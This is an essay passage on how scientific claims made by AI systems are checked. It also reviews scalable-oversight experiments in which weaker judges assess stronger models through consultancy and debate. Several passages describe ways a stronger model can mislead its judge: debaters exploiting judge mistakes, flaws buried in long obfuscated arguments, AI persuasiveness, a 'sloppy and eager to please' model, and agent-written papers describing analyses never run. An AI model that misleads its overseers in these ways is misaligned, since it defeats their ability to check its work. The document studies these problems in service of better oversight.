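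In many fields, expert consensus is good evidence because people have been able to check earlier consensuses, for example by seeing whether patients recovered or bridges stood. Nobody has such a record for life beyond Earth. A survey in which 65% of astrobiologists rejected the K2-18 b claim is a fair measure of how experts saw the evidence, and a useful corrective to the headlines. But nobody knows how often a majority of that size is right, or whether the 7% who accepted the claim are better or worse judges than the rest.

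That could begin to change if a mission brings back the sample of the Mars rock and laboratories settle the question. Even then, researchers could score only the group as a whole, because the team deleted the voting records that would have identified individual experts. Deleting them protects people who give an unpopular answer. The team plans to repeat both surveys in 2028, which will show whether astrobiologists have changed their minds, but not whether they were right to unless the answer is known by then.

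## Scientific claims made by AI systems, and how they were checked

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and people using AI announced many scientific results, and outsiders had to judge them. Checking went very differently for a theorem about encryption, a pattern in DNA, a list of alleged errors in astrophysics papers, and signs of life in rocks more than three billion years old.

### A theorem about lattice cryptography

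On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography found by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem very hard even for a quantum computer, so cryptographers build encryption on them. NIST, the US standards agency, has two standards based on such problems, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both run faster because their lattices have extra algebraic structure.

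One paper describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, so the theorems themselves are not in doubt.

But the main theorem is about growth. It says how the attack's running time increases with $n$, the size of each structured block in the lattice, when the number of blocks is fixed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

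$$n^{O(\log n)}.$$

The letter $O$ stands for a constant that the theorem does not specify, and that constant determines whether the attack is practical. Both NIST standards use $n = 256$, whose base-2 logarithm is 8. If the constant were 1, the attack would take $256^8 = 2^{64}$ steps, which large computers can perform. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those are far from feasible.

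The theorem still matters to cryptographers because it shows that enlarging the blocks would add much less security than expected. The computation the attack needs has an exponent proportional to $(\log_2 n)^2$, so doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64 to 81 times the same constant. If the exponent were proportional to $n$, it would double. The standards instead scale by adding more blocks and keeping $n$ at 256.

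People had to work out how much computation the attack would need at the sizes in use, whether it was likely to improve, and what engineers should do in the meantime, because the Lean proof covers none of this. Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but can't say whether it will work against the standards. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and standardising more systems built on different mathematics. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) similarly advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident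 in its standards.

Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, summarised the result as a slight weakening of the mathematics behind the two standards. According to the panel, however, the standards are no easier to break than before at their present size, while structured lattices lose much of their expected security at very large sizes. A reader could have the full machine-checked proof and still not know which finding a summary should emphasise.

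The panel's estimate of the resources the attack needs is also less rigorous evidence than the theorem, and the panel used AI models to help produce it. That is probably fine here, because the estimate would have to be wrong by an astronomical factor to change the advice. If the attack had been close to practical, I would expect cryptographers to want the estimate redone by hand.

Anthropic also said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. The panel counts this as part of its evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A program can check a proof but not a failed search, whose value as evidence depends on how thorough it was. That is presumably why the panel asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they put into each.

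A strict proof check can also reject a flawed proof that contains a useful idea. In *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, Lee (2026) describes how Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi asked Claude about the jamming problem, which concerns disordered systems that suddenly turn rigid. Claude's first proof reportedly had many errors, and the proof checker Lean would have rejected it. The two physicists saw that its approach was promising, pursued it, and reached a surprisingly simple solution.

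### A repeating pattern around a known enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and that the laboratory had made its first discovery. Claude agents there read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test the agents' reports by experiment. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, reports that a system of 950 agents worked for 21 hours on libraries of DNA sequences and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around an enzyme. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before. Anthropic compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

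Anyone with the sequences can easily check whether the pattern exists. Biologists argued about whether it counted as a discovery and whether it was new.

On the first point, one biologist objected that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed. The history of CRISPR supports the objection. Researchers in Japan noticed the CRISPR repeats in a bacterium in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007, and no one turned that system into a tool for cutting chosen DNA until 2012. Judged by that example, Anthropic's agents had reached the 1987 stage. Bacterial genomes contain many odd patterns, and most will not lead to anything like CRISPR.

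This part of the dispute should get easier to settle with time. If the enzyme and the repeats work together, laboratory experiments can show it, and Anthropic's own procedure includes such experiments. If they do show it, picking one promising pattern out of millions of sequences would look like a real contribution, even though people did the rest.

Novelty is harder to check. An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If he is right about the match, the pattern was not new to science. The agents may still have found it independently, but no experiment on the enzyme can show whether they did. That requires knowing what the agents had access to, including the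 model's training data. Anthropic holds those records, so outsiders depend on the company for evidence about its own claim.

The match also gives the biological finding some support if Claude and the Copenhagen team reached the same pattern separately. It adds none if Claude picked up the idea from the team, much as two analyses of K2-18 b add little support to each other when they use the same laboratory measurements.

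Mathematicians have had the same argument. In August 2026 OpenAI released 10 AI-generated math results. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some experts called the release research misconduct because it did not properly cite earlier ideas. A proof checker can't resolve this complaint because it only checks whether a theorem follows from its premises, not who thought of the argument first.

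### The audit of astrophysics papers

In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced in a post that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. His website listed 872. He described an index of about 150,000 papers, an audit of 50,000, and progressively closer checks on thousands more.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined what those numbers meant. The model had screened the 50,000 papers only for problems such as retractions, plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and had found very few. The close reading covered the 200 most-cited papers and another 459 added later. The headline figure came mainly from those 659 papers, which works out at about 1.3 major errors per paper in some of the most heavily used work in the field. A rate that high could mean that astrophysics is in serious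 trouble, or that the model's criteria for a major error are too broad.

Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked a colleague, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey, to look at a few entries on papers that Torrey knew. The first entry concerns a 2015 paper in which Ma, Hopkins and colleagues simulated how galaxies build up elements heavier than helium. Larger galaxies contain more of these elements, and the paper says that its simulations agree with how this relation has changed over cosmic time. Astronomers infer the amounts from the light of glowing gas using formulas called calibrations, and different calibrations give different answers. The model's criticism was that the agreement depends on mixing calibrations from different periods.

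Torrey granted that "simulations match observations" is perhaps a generous description, but said that evidence supports it and that it is not an error. He found the model's proposed correction barely readable. He also objected that it relies on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each calibration is known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, since he is an author of one of the papers that criticise its claim.

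Durrett's other example, the fourth on the list, is a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on how to simulate exploding stars. A simulation has to share out an explosion's momentum among the surrounding parcels of gas. If the explosion is at rest, the pushes $\Delta p_i$ in all directions must cancel:

$$\sum_i \Delta p_i = 0.$$

The model claimed that the paper breaks this rule by boosting each parcel's push separately to allow for effects too small to simulate. The general point is correct, because multiplying each term by a different factor $f_i$ usually leaves a remainder, but the model may still have misread the paper. To judge whether this is a major error, a checker has to find out which quantity the authors said they conserve, at which step, and whether the remainder is large enough to affect any result.

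Neither dispute has a known correct answer, although anyone can read the papers. The claim that "the simulations agree with the observations" is partly a judgement about how close is close enough, and a specialist makes that judgement with a sense of what researchers in the field already know and allow for.

AI systems are better at finding errors when the errors are clear-cut. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own area. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof of his own that he had wondered about for some time. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker based on GPT-5 to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed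 263 (83%).

That 83% is the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Tests of AI checkers more often emphasise recall, the share of real errors they find. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that recall on policy research rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. Opus 5.5, the model Handmer used, also scored 99% at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, according to a Russian news report, Гоменюк's (2026) *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*.

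A checker can have excellent recall and still produce a mostly useless list. Suppose one in five of the 659 papers contains a single major error, and the checker finds 99% of them. That is about 131 correct flags. If it also raises one false alarm per paper, there will be 790 flags in total, and only about one in six will be right. (The error rate and the false alarms are invented; nobody has measured either for this audit.)

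Torrey's examples don't supply those numbers, because he looked at only a few of the 872 entries and chose papers he knew. They show that the list contains bad entries near the top, which is enough to discredit the headline figure as it stands, but the list may also contain many real errors. Specialists could find out with fairly little effort by checking a random sample. With 100 flags, they could estimate the share that are correct to within about 10 percentage points, provided they could agree on what counts as an error.

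The human side can also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. In most of the audited cases, the benchmark was at fault, for example because the reference solution was wrong or the question was ambiguous. After corrections, one model's score on a set of hard physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

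### What checking costs

Durrett says that experts spotted the audit's mistakes quickly, but that the exercise still ended up using human time to fix AI errors. Even quick checks add up. At half an hour per entry, a specialist would need 436 hours, or about 11 working weeks, to go through all 872 entries, and 50 hours for the 100-entry sample. The work would fall to people who know the papers, and there may be only a handful of them for any given topic.

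Producing results has meanwhile become much cheaper. OpenAI's 10 mathematical results took $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and gave experts nearly 250 pages to read. Results in cryptography have cost more. In July 2026, before the lattice results, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing, and that people mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and verified the results afterwards.

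Checking at the end is only possible when the final result can be judged on its own. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes guiding an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a theoretical calculation over 110 drafts. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year. But he found the model sloppy and eager to please, and says his expertise was essential for judging its accuracy. So a physicist working this way can't hand the supervision to someone less qualified.

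Scientists also get little credit for checking AI predictions, which gives young biologists a career incentive to produce predictions instead. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a model that was trained on 22 million enzymes and used to predict the unknown functions of 450 others. The paper presenting those predictions appeared in *Nature Communications* and drew 22,000 views. Another scientist later checked the predictions carefully and found many errors, but that correction got far less attention.

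Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that people can't check thousands of AI-written papers by hand, so AI will have to do it. The price of a given level of recall has dropped steeply, by about 90-fold in a year for a checker that finds half the errors. But somebody still has to validate the checkers against cases with known errors. Policy papers offer plenty of these cases, but there may be none for claims about the distant past.

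### Signs of life in very old rocks

In November 2025 Michael Wong, Anirudh Prabhu and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that machine learning had found chemical traces of life in rocks about 3.3 billion years old. Earlier molecular evidence went back only about 1.7 billion years. People designed the study and wrote it up, so it is not a discovery by an autonomous agent, but the judgement about each rock came from a pattern that a program had learned and that no chemist could see in the data.

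Very old rocks rarely preserve the molecules that organisms made, because heat and pressure break the molecules into small fragments, many of which could equally have come from lifeless chemistry. Wong and colleagues looked for a pattern in the whole mixture of fragments. They heated 406 samples, including modern organisms, fossils, meteorites and ancient sediments, until the organic matter broke apart, then separated the pieces and measured their masses. They trained a classifier on samples of known origin, and it distinguished biological from non-biological material with more than 90% accuracy.

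That accuracy was measured on samples of known origin. It may not hold for the oldest rocks, which are interesting because their origin is unknown. They have been buried and heated for far longer than most of the training samples. The meteorites used as lifeless examples are also a poor match for lifeless rocks from Earth. A classifier could do well by learning what meteorites look like, and then label an old lifeless sediment biological because it doesn't look like a meteorite.

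The share of rock samples that the classifier labelled biological fell with age, to about half for those more than 2.5 billion years old. The traces of life may have faded, or some of the carbon may never have come from life. The classifier's output alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

The strength of a positive result as evidence of life depends on how often the classifier flags biological carbon in rocks of that age, and how often it flags non-biological carbon in them. The first rate divided by the second is the Bayes factor, the number by which a positive result multiplies the odds of life. If the classifier flags half of the old biological samples and 5% of the old non-biological ones, the factor is 10. If it flags 25% of the non-biological ones, the factor is 2, and at 50% a positive result doesn't change the odds. To measure the second rate, geologists would need sediments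 of that age whose carbon everyone agrees is non-biological, and those are very hard to find.

Most geologists already believed that life existed 3.3 billion years ago, partly because of older layered mounds that were apparently built by microbes. This makes the conclusion plausible, but it also makes it a weak test of the method, since a classifier biased towards "biological" would have produced the same result.

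Researchers could narrow the gap without finding new rocks. They could heat and compress samples of known biological and non-biological origin to imitate billions of years of burial and see when the classifier begins to fail. They could also train it only on young samples and test it on the oldest ones with secure labels. If accuracy held steady as the age difference grew, applying the method to even older samples would be more reasonable. That would still be extrapolation, and weeks of laboratory heating may not alter samples the way slow burial does.

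### How these cases came to light

These examples are not a random sample. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, chose to announce the lattice theorem and the DNA pattern. Handmer chose a striking number. Durrett works with astronomers and picked entries that made the audit look bad. Counting how often AI claims held up across such cases would mostly measure what people find worth publicising.

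A better starting point is a set of AI-written papers that were not chosen for being impressive. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 such papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. They found integrity defects in 114, or 84%, and none of the papers met all the criteria scientists had set. Only three of the nine AI agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These figures apply to those agents and tasks, and a company that spends $100,000 on one problem may do much better.

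The study also pointed out the limits of checking only the finished manuscript. A paper can describe an analysis that the agent never ran, or leave out twenty that it ran and discarded. A reader can't detect either from the final text, but could with the full record of the agent's work. Such records would also contain the most useful evidence about the DNA pattern and the failed attacks on unstructured lattices.

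Even a count based on a random sample of papers would miss the AI errors that nobody is in a position to recognise. Torrey could fault the astrophysics audit because he knew the papers, and the Copenhagen team could question the DNA finding because it recognised its own work. Errors that nobody can recognise are most likely where the ground truth is unavailable.

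## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger models

Researchers can count the errors a judge misses only if they know the correct answers themselves. Those who study scalable oversight therefore choose questions with known answers, have a strong model argue for one of the answers, and ask a weaker judge, either a person or another model, whether to accept it. They then check the judge's verdicts against the answer key. An oversight method succeeds if the judge is right more often with it than alone or with simpler help.

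### Sandwiching

The design comes from an idea called sandwiching, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) credits to 2021 work by Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability at some task falls between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. The ordinary people try to get correct work out of the model without asking the specialists, who mark the result afterwards. This is practice for a time when models outperform everyone, including the specialists who would otherwise mark their work.

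In a 2022 Anthropic experiment, participants could chat with an unreliable model while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cautions that other researchers have found that the benefits of human-AI teams depend heavily on the task. The experiment was also an easy test of oversight, since nobody had told the model to defend a wrong answer.

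Later experiments use a setup called consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as this judge. That includes a scientist reading a paper written by an AI system.

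### How debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the judge a second model that argues the other side. A typical debate experiment goes like this:

1. The experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and record which the judge favours and how confidently.
2. They assign each answer to one of two copies of a strong model.
3. Both copies write opening arguments at the same time, so that neither has the advantage of replying.
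4. Each copy reads the other's argument and responds, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The judge reads the transcript and chooses again.
6. The experimenters compare both choices with the answer key.

If a developer used debate for training, the copy that won over the judge would get the reward.

Debate favours the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a wrong answer has to keep its whole argument consistent, while its opponent needs to find only one weak point. The judge only has to recognise that point once the opponent has shown it. For example, if a model falsely claims that a program works, its opponent can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can run the program on that input. If lying is generally harder in this way, honest debaters would usually win, and training models to win would make them more honest.

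All of this assumes that the opponent can find the weak point and that the judge can check it.

### Results up to 2024

In 2022, in the first experiments with people, short debates did not help judges answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same setup in 2024 and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, both human and AI. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further, which is reassuring because more persuasive debaters could easily have been more misleading.

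Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gains in earlier debate experiments came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, not from better checking.

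A debate over K2-18 b would be closer to Kenton's setup, because the telescope data are available to everyone and neither side has hidden evidence that settles the question. Debaters could still supply expertise that a lay judge lacks.

These results also show that the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. A consultant has to argue for wrong answers half the time, which can make judges less accurate than they would be on their own. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping judges much.

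### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, avoided that problem by measuring judges before and after the AI arguments. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labelled true or false by checking them against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Copies of GPT-4o argued with access to references, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

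The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Sceptical and mainstream judges each gained about 7 points from debate. Consultancy lowered accuracy only among the mainstream judges, from 63.4% to about 56%.

The consultancy sessions also show that a single model's success in convincing someone is only weak evidence that the model is right. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. The ratio of these rates gives a Bayes factor of about 1.5, so someone who started at even odds that the consultant was right, and learned only that the judge had switched, should move to odds of about 3 to 2.

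Debate improved the judges' confidence ratings, but not by enough to make them useful. Rahman and colleagues scored the ratings with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. They would have scored about 0.21 in the debate sessions if they had reported 70% confidence every time.

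The public disputed these claims much more than scientists did. The researchers could label the claims because the literature contained an answer, and the debaters could cite that literature. The dispute over K2-18 b is within the literature itself, so there is no settled answer to use as a label or cite.

### Science questions, with people and models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of human and AI judges, with 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. The questions were about 10 developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The team chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might have to decide what US policy on them had been in the 1970s. Two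 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of at most 100 words each.

These are the main accuracies from this experiment and from the COVID-19 study, with the AI judges that had no beliefs planted in their instructions:

| Questions | Method | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | People | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | People | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
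| Science and technology | Consultancy | People | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Science and technology | Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Science and technology | Debate | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain for people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The judges in the debate group started 10 points below those in the consultancy group and finished only 9 points above them. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and with so few judges, a 9-point gap could easily be chance. Even after debate, the judges were wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

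Supervisors could do better by acting only on confident verdicts. In a larger pool of judges who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65%, while letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy.

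Results for AI judges were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, and the small model Gemma fell to chance accuracy. Some judges had little room to improve because they started at around 85%, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. The team also put false beliefs in the judges' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, though the researchers concede that it may just have been following the instructions.

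Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat but not much weaker than the debaters. That fits the results for the AI judges, since Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability and Gemma too far behind. It doesn't fit the results for the human judges, who were presumably the weakest but still benefited. The team calls the explanation tentative, and nobody yet has a good account of which judges debate will help.

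### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues come closest to one. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution, and another, the critic, decides whether to agree, so neither is assigned a position. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The team tested five pairings of debater and judge on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all of which a computer can mark.

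Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution is the more serious error in training because it teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

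The pairings that improved were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. A single critique also worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals, and would take less computation.

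A judge could check some criticisms of the K2-18 b claim. For example, anyone with the software can rerun the fit to see whether the evidence for DMS disappears once the model includes propyne. A judge couldn't run a similar test of the criticism that the signal probably comes from some chemistry nobody has thought of.

Elasky and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers measure both conditions before relying on debate, but testing whether the critic outperforms the judge requires known correct answers. Developers could run this test on programming problems and would then have to assume that the result carries over to claims they cannot check. The team says it has not tested this assumption.

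The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win debates, and such training may change how they argue. Carro and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which models trained with debate were less likely to get high scores without doing the task properly than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment, training with a weaker judge improved models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

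### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater may be able to win without exploiting the judge's weaknesses if its argument is complicated enough. Suppose it defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The judge has time to check only one step. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but has to guess where the mistake is, so it picks the wrong step 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a sound step and has no reason to reject the argument.

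In what researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem, finding the mistake in an argument may take more computation than either side has. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because many true conclusions also need long arguments. Expert critics don't remove the problem either, since they may also lack the computation to find the mistake. By contrast, the calibration error in the phosphine dispute went unnoticed at first, but another group found it by rerunning the analysis.

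In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to say which is false. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debaters break that claim down in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check.

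In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The conclusion no longer looks secure, although nobody has found the mistake. A prover that can't locate the mistake has no particular estimate to challenge.

However, an honest prover with 100 sound steps could receive the same estimates. Its conclusion would also come out at 37%, and each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, which is very hard to demonstrate. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates shift slightly. For example, a conclusion that needs only one of three independent lines of evidence, each 90% reliable, has a probability of 99.9%, and lowering each line to 89% barely changes it. For the guarantee to hold, the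 honest side must be able to find a stable argument for the truth, and the judge must be reliable on the smallest claims.

The case for DMS on K2-18 b is not stable in this sense, because the near-infrared evidence mostly disappears once analysts allow an offset between the instruments. None of the experiments described here tested prover-estimator debate, so it remains a theoretical answer to the problem.

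### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most oversight experiments score only the verdict, so a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a mistaken reason still gets full marks. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) separated the verdict from the reason. They collected long solutions in which experts had marked the errors, and asked models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it.

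The table gives the best model's results. The F1 score for verdicts runs from 0 to 1, and is high if the model accepts most correct solutions and few flawed ones. It isn't on the same scale as the percentages, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

| Material | Verdicts, best model (F1) | Actual error identified, best model | Actual error identified, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
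| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | Not measured |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | Not measured |
| Arguments about computer programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Program arguments with a right verdict but faulty reasons | Not applicable | 40% | 26% |

GPT-4o shows the difference most clearly. On graduate-level science, it judged whether a solution was flawed about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but it was noticeably worse at locating the flaw. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The human figures are not a demanding benchmark either. The medical figure comes from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians had agreed on the answer key.

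The arguments in the last row have correct conclusions about whether a program works, but their reasoning is faulty. Both models and people often missed the faults. Recchia and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to spot in an argument whose conclusion is wrong. Programmers also disagreed about what the errors were, so ambiguity in the task may explain part of the low score.

This is a serious weakness when nobody can check the scientific claim. Someone might reject the DMS claim because sensational announcements usually turn out to be wrong. If K2-18 b has no DMS, that person was right, but would also have rejected a sound detection for the same reason. A judge who can name the specific fault, such as a gas missing from the model, is more likely to be right about the next claim too.

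### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer key even in principle, so researchers have to use expert opinion instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

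On the remaining 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Random guessing would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, and the team tested many models, so this score is weak evidence of skill. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

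Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 77% partly because the team discarded pairs on which the researchers were unsure or saw little difference, so 77% is their agreement on the easier cases. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work, so a model that disagrees with the researchers may have poor judgement or better judgement than theirs, and the score can't distinguish the two.

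Models do far better when they can see the results of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments, a second model ran them and reported the results, and the first then decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4 times. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model can be good at research that returns a score and still judge research poorly when there is no score.

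### Persuasion as a hazard for judges

Models struggle to match experts' judgement, but they have become better than experts at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text conversations with members of the British public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

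The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for less informed people).

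Policy questions have no answer key, so this experiment measured changes of opinion rather than errors. It doesn't show that AI systems mislead people more than human persuaders do. But it is worrying for any arrangement where a single AI system argues for its own result, because the judge may be persuaded by the number of claims rather than their quality.

Debate offers some protection, since both sides can produce claims equally fast. A word limit might also help, and Carro and colleagues used one to hold their judges' attention. But a careful argument about a spectrum involves the instrument, the data reduction, the model space and the other gases that could explain it, and a judge who reads only 100 words at a time may never see the detail that matters.

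### Arguing adds no data

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on having a known answer, or at least a panel's opinion, to compare the verdicts with. A method that passes such tests may still fail on questions with no known answer, and nobody could tell from the verdicts that it had failed. Collins raised the same difficulty about calibrating a detector with substitute signals.

There is also a limit on what debate could achieve even if it worked perfectly. Let $G$ be the claim that a planet has a certain gas, $D$ the telescope data and $T$ the transcript of a debate. If the debaters know nothing about this planet beyond the data, then for an ideal judge who already understands the data and the relevant science,

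$$P(G \mid D,T)=P(G \mid D).$$

The transcript makes no difference to an ideal judge. It can help a real judge, who may not have noticed that propyne fits as well as DMS, but only to get closer to what the ideal judge would believe. If the data leave the odds at 3 to 2, a judge who picks the likelier answer will be right 60% of the time over many such cases, and no argument can improve on that. A judge who is 90% sure after the debate has been misled, even if the answer is correct.

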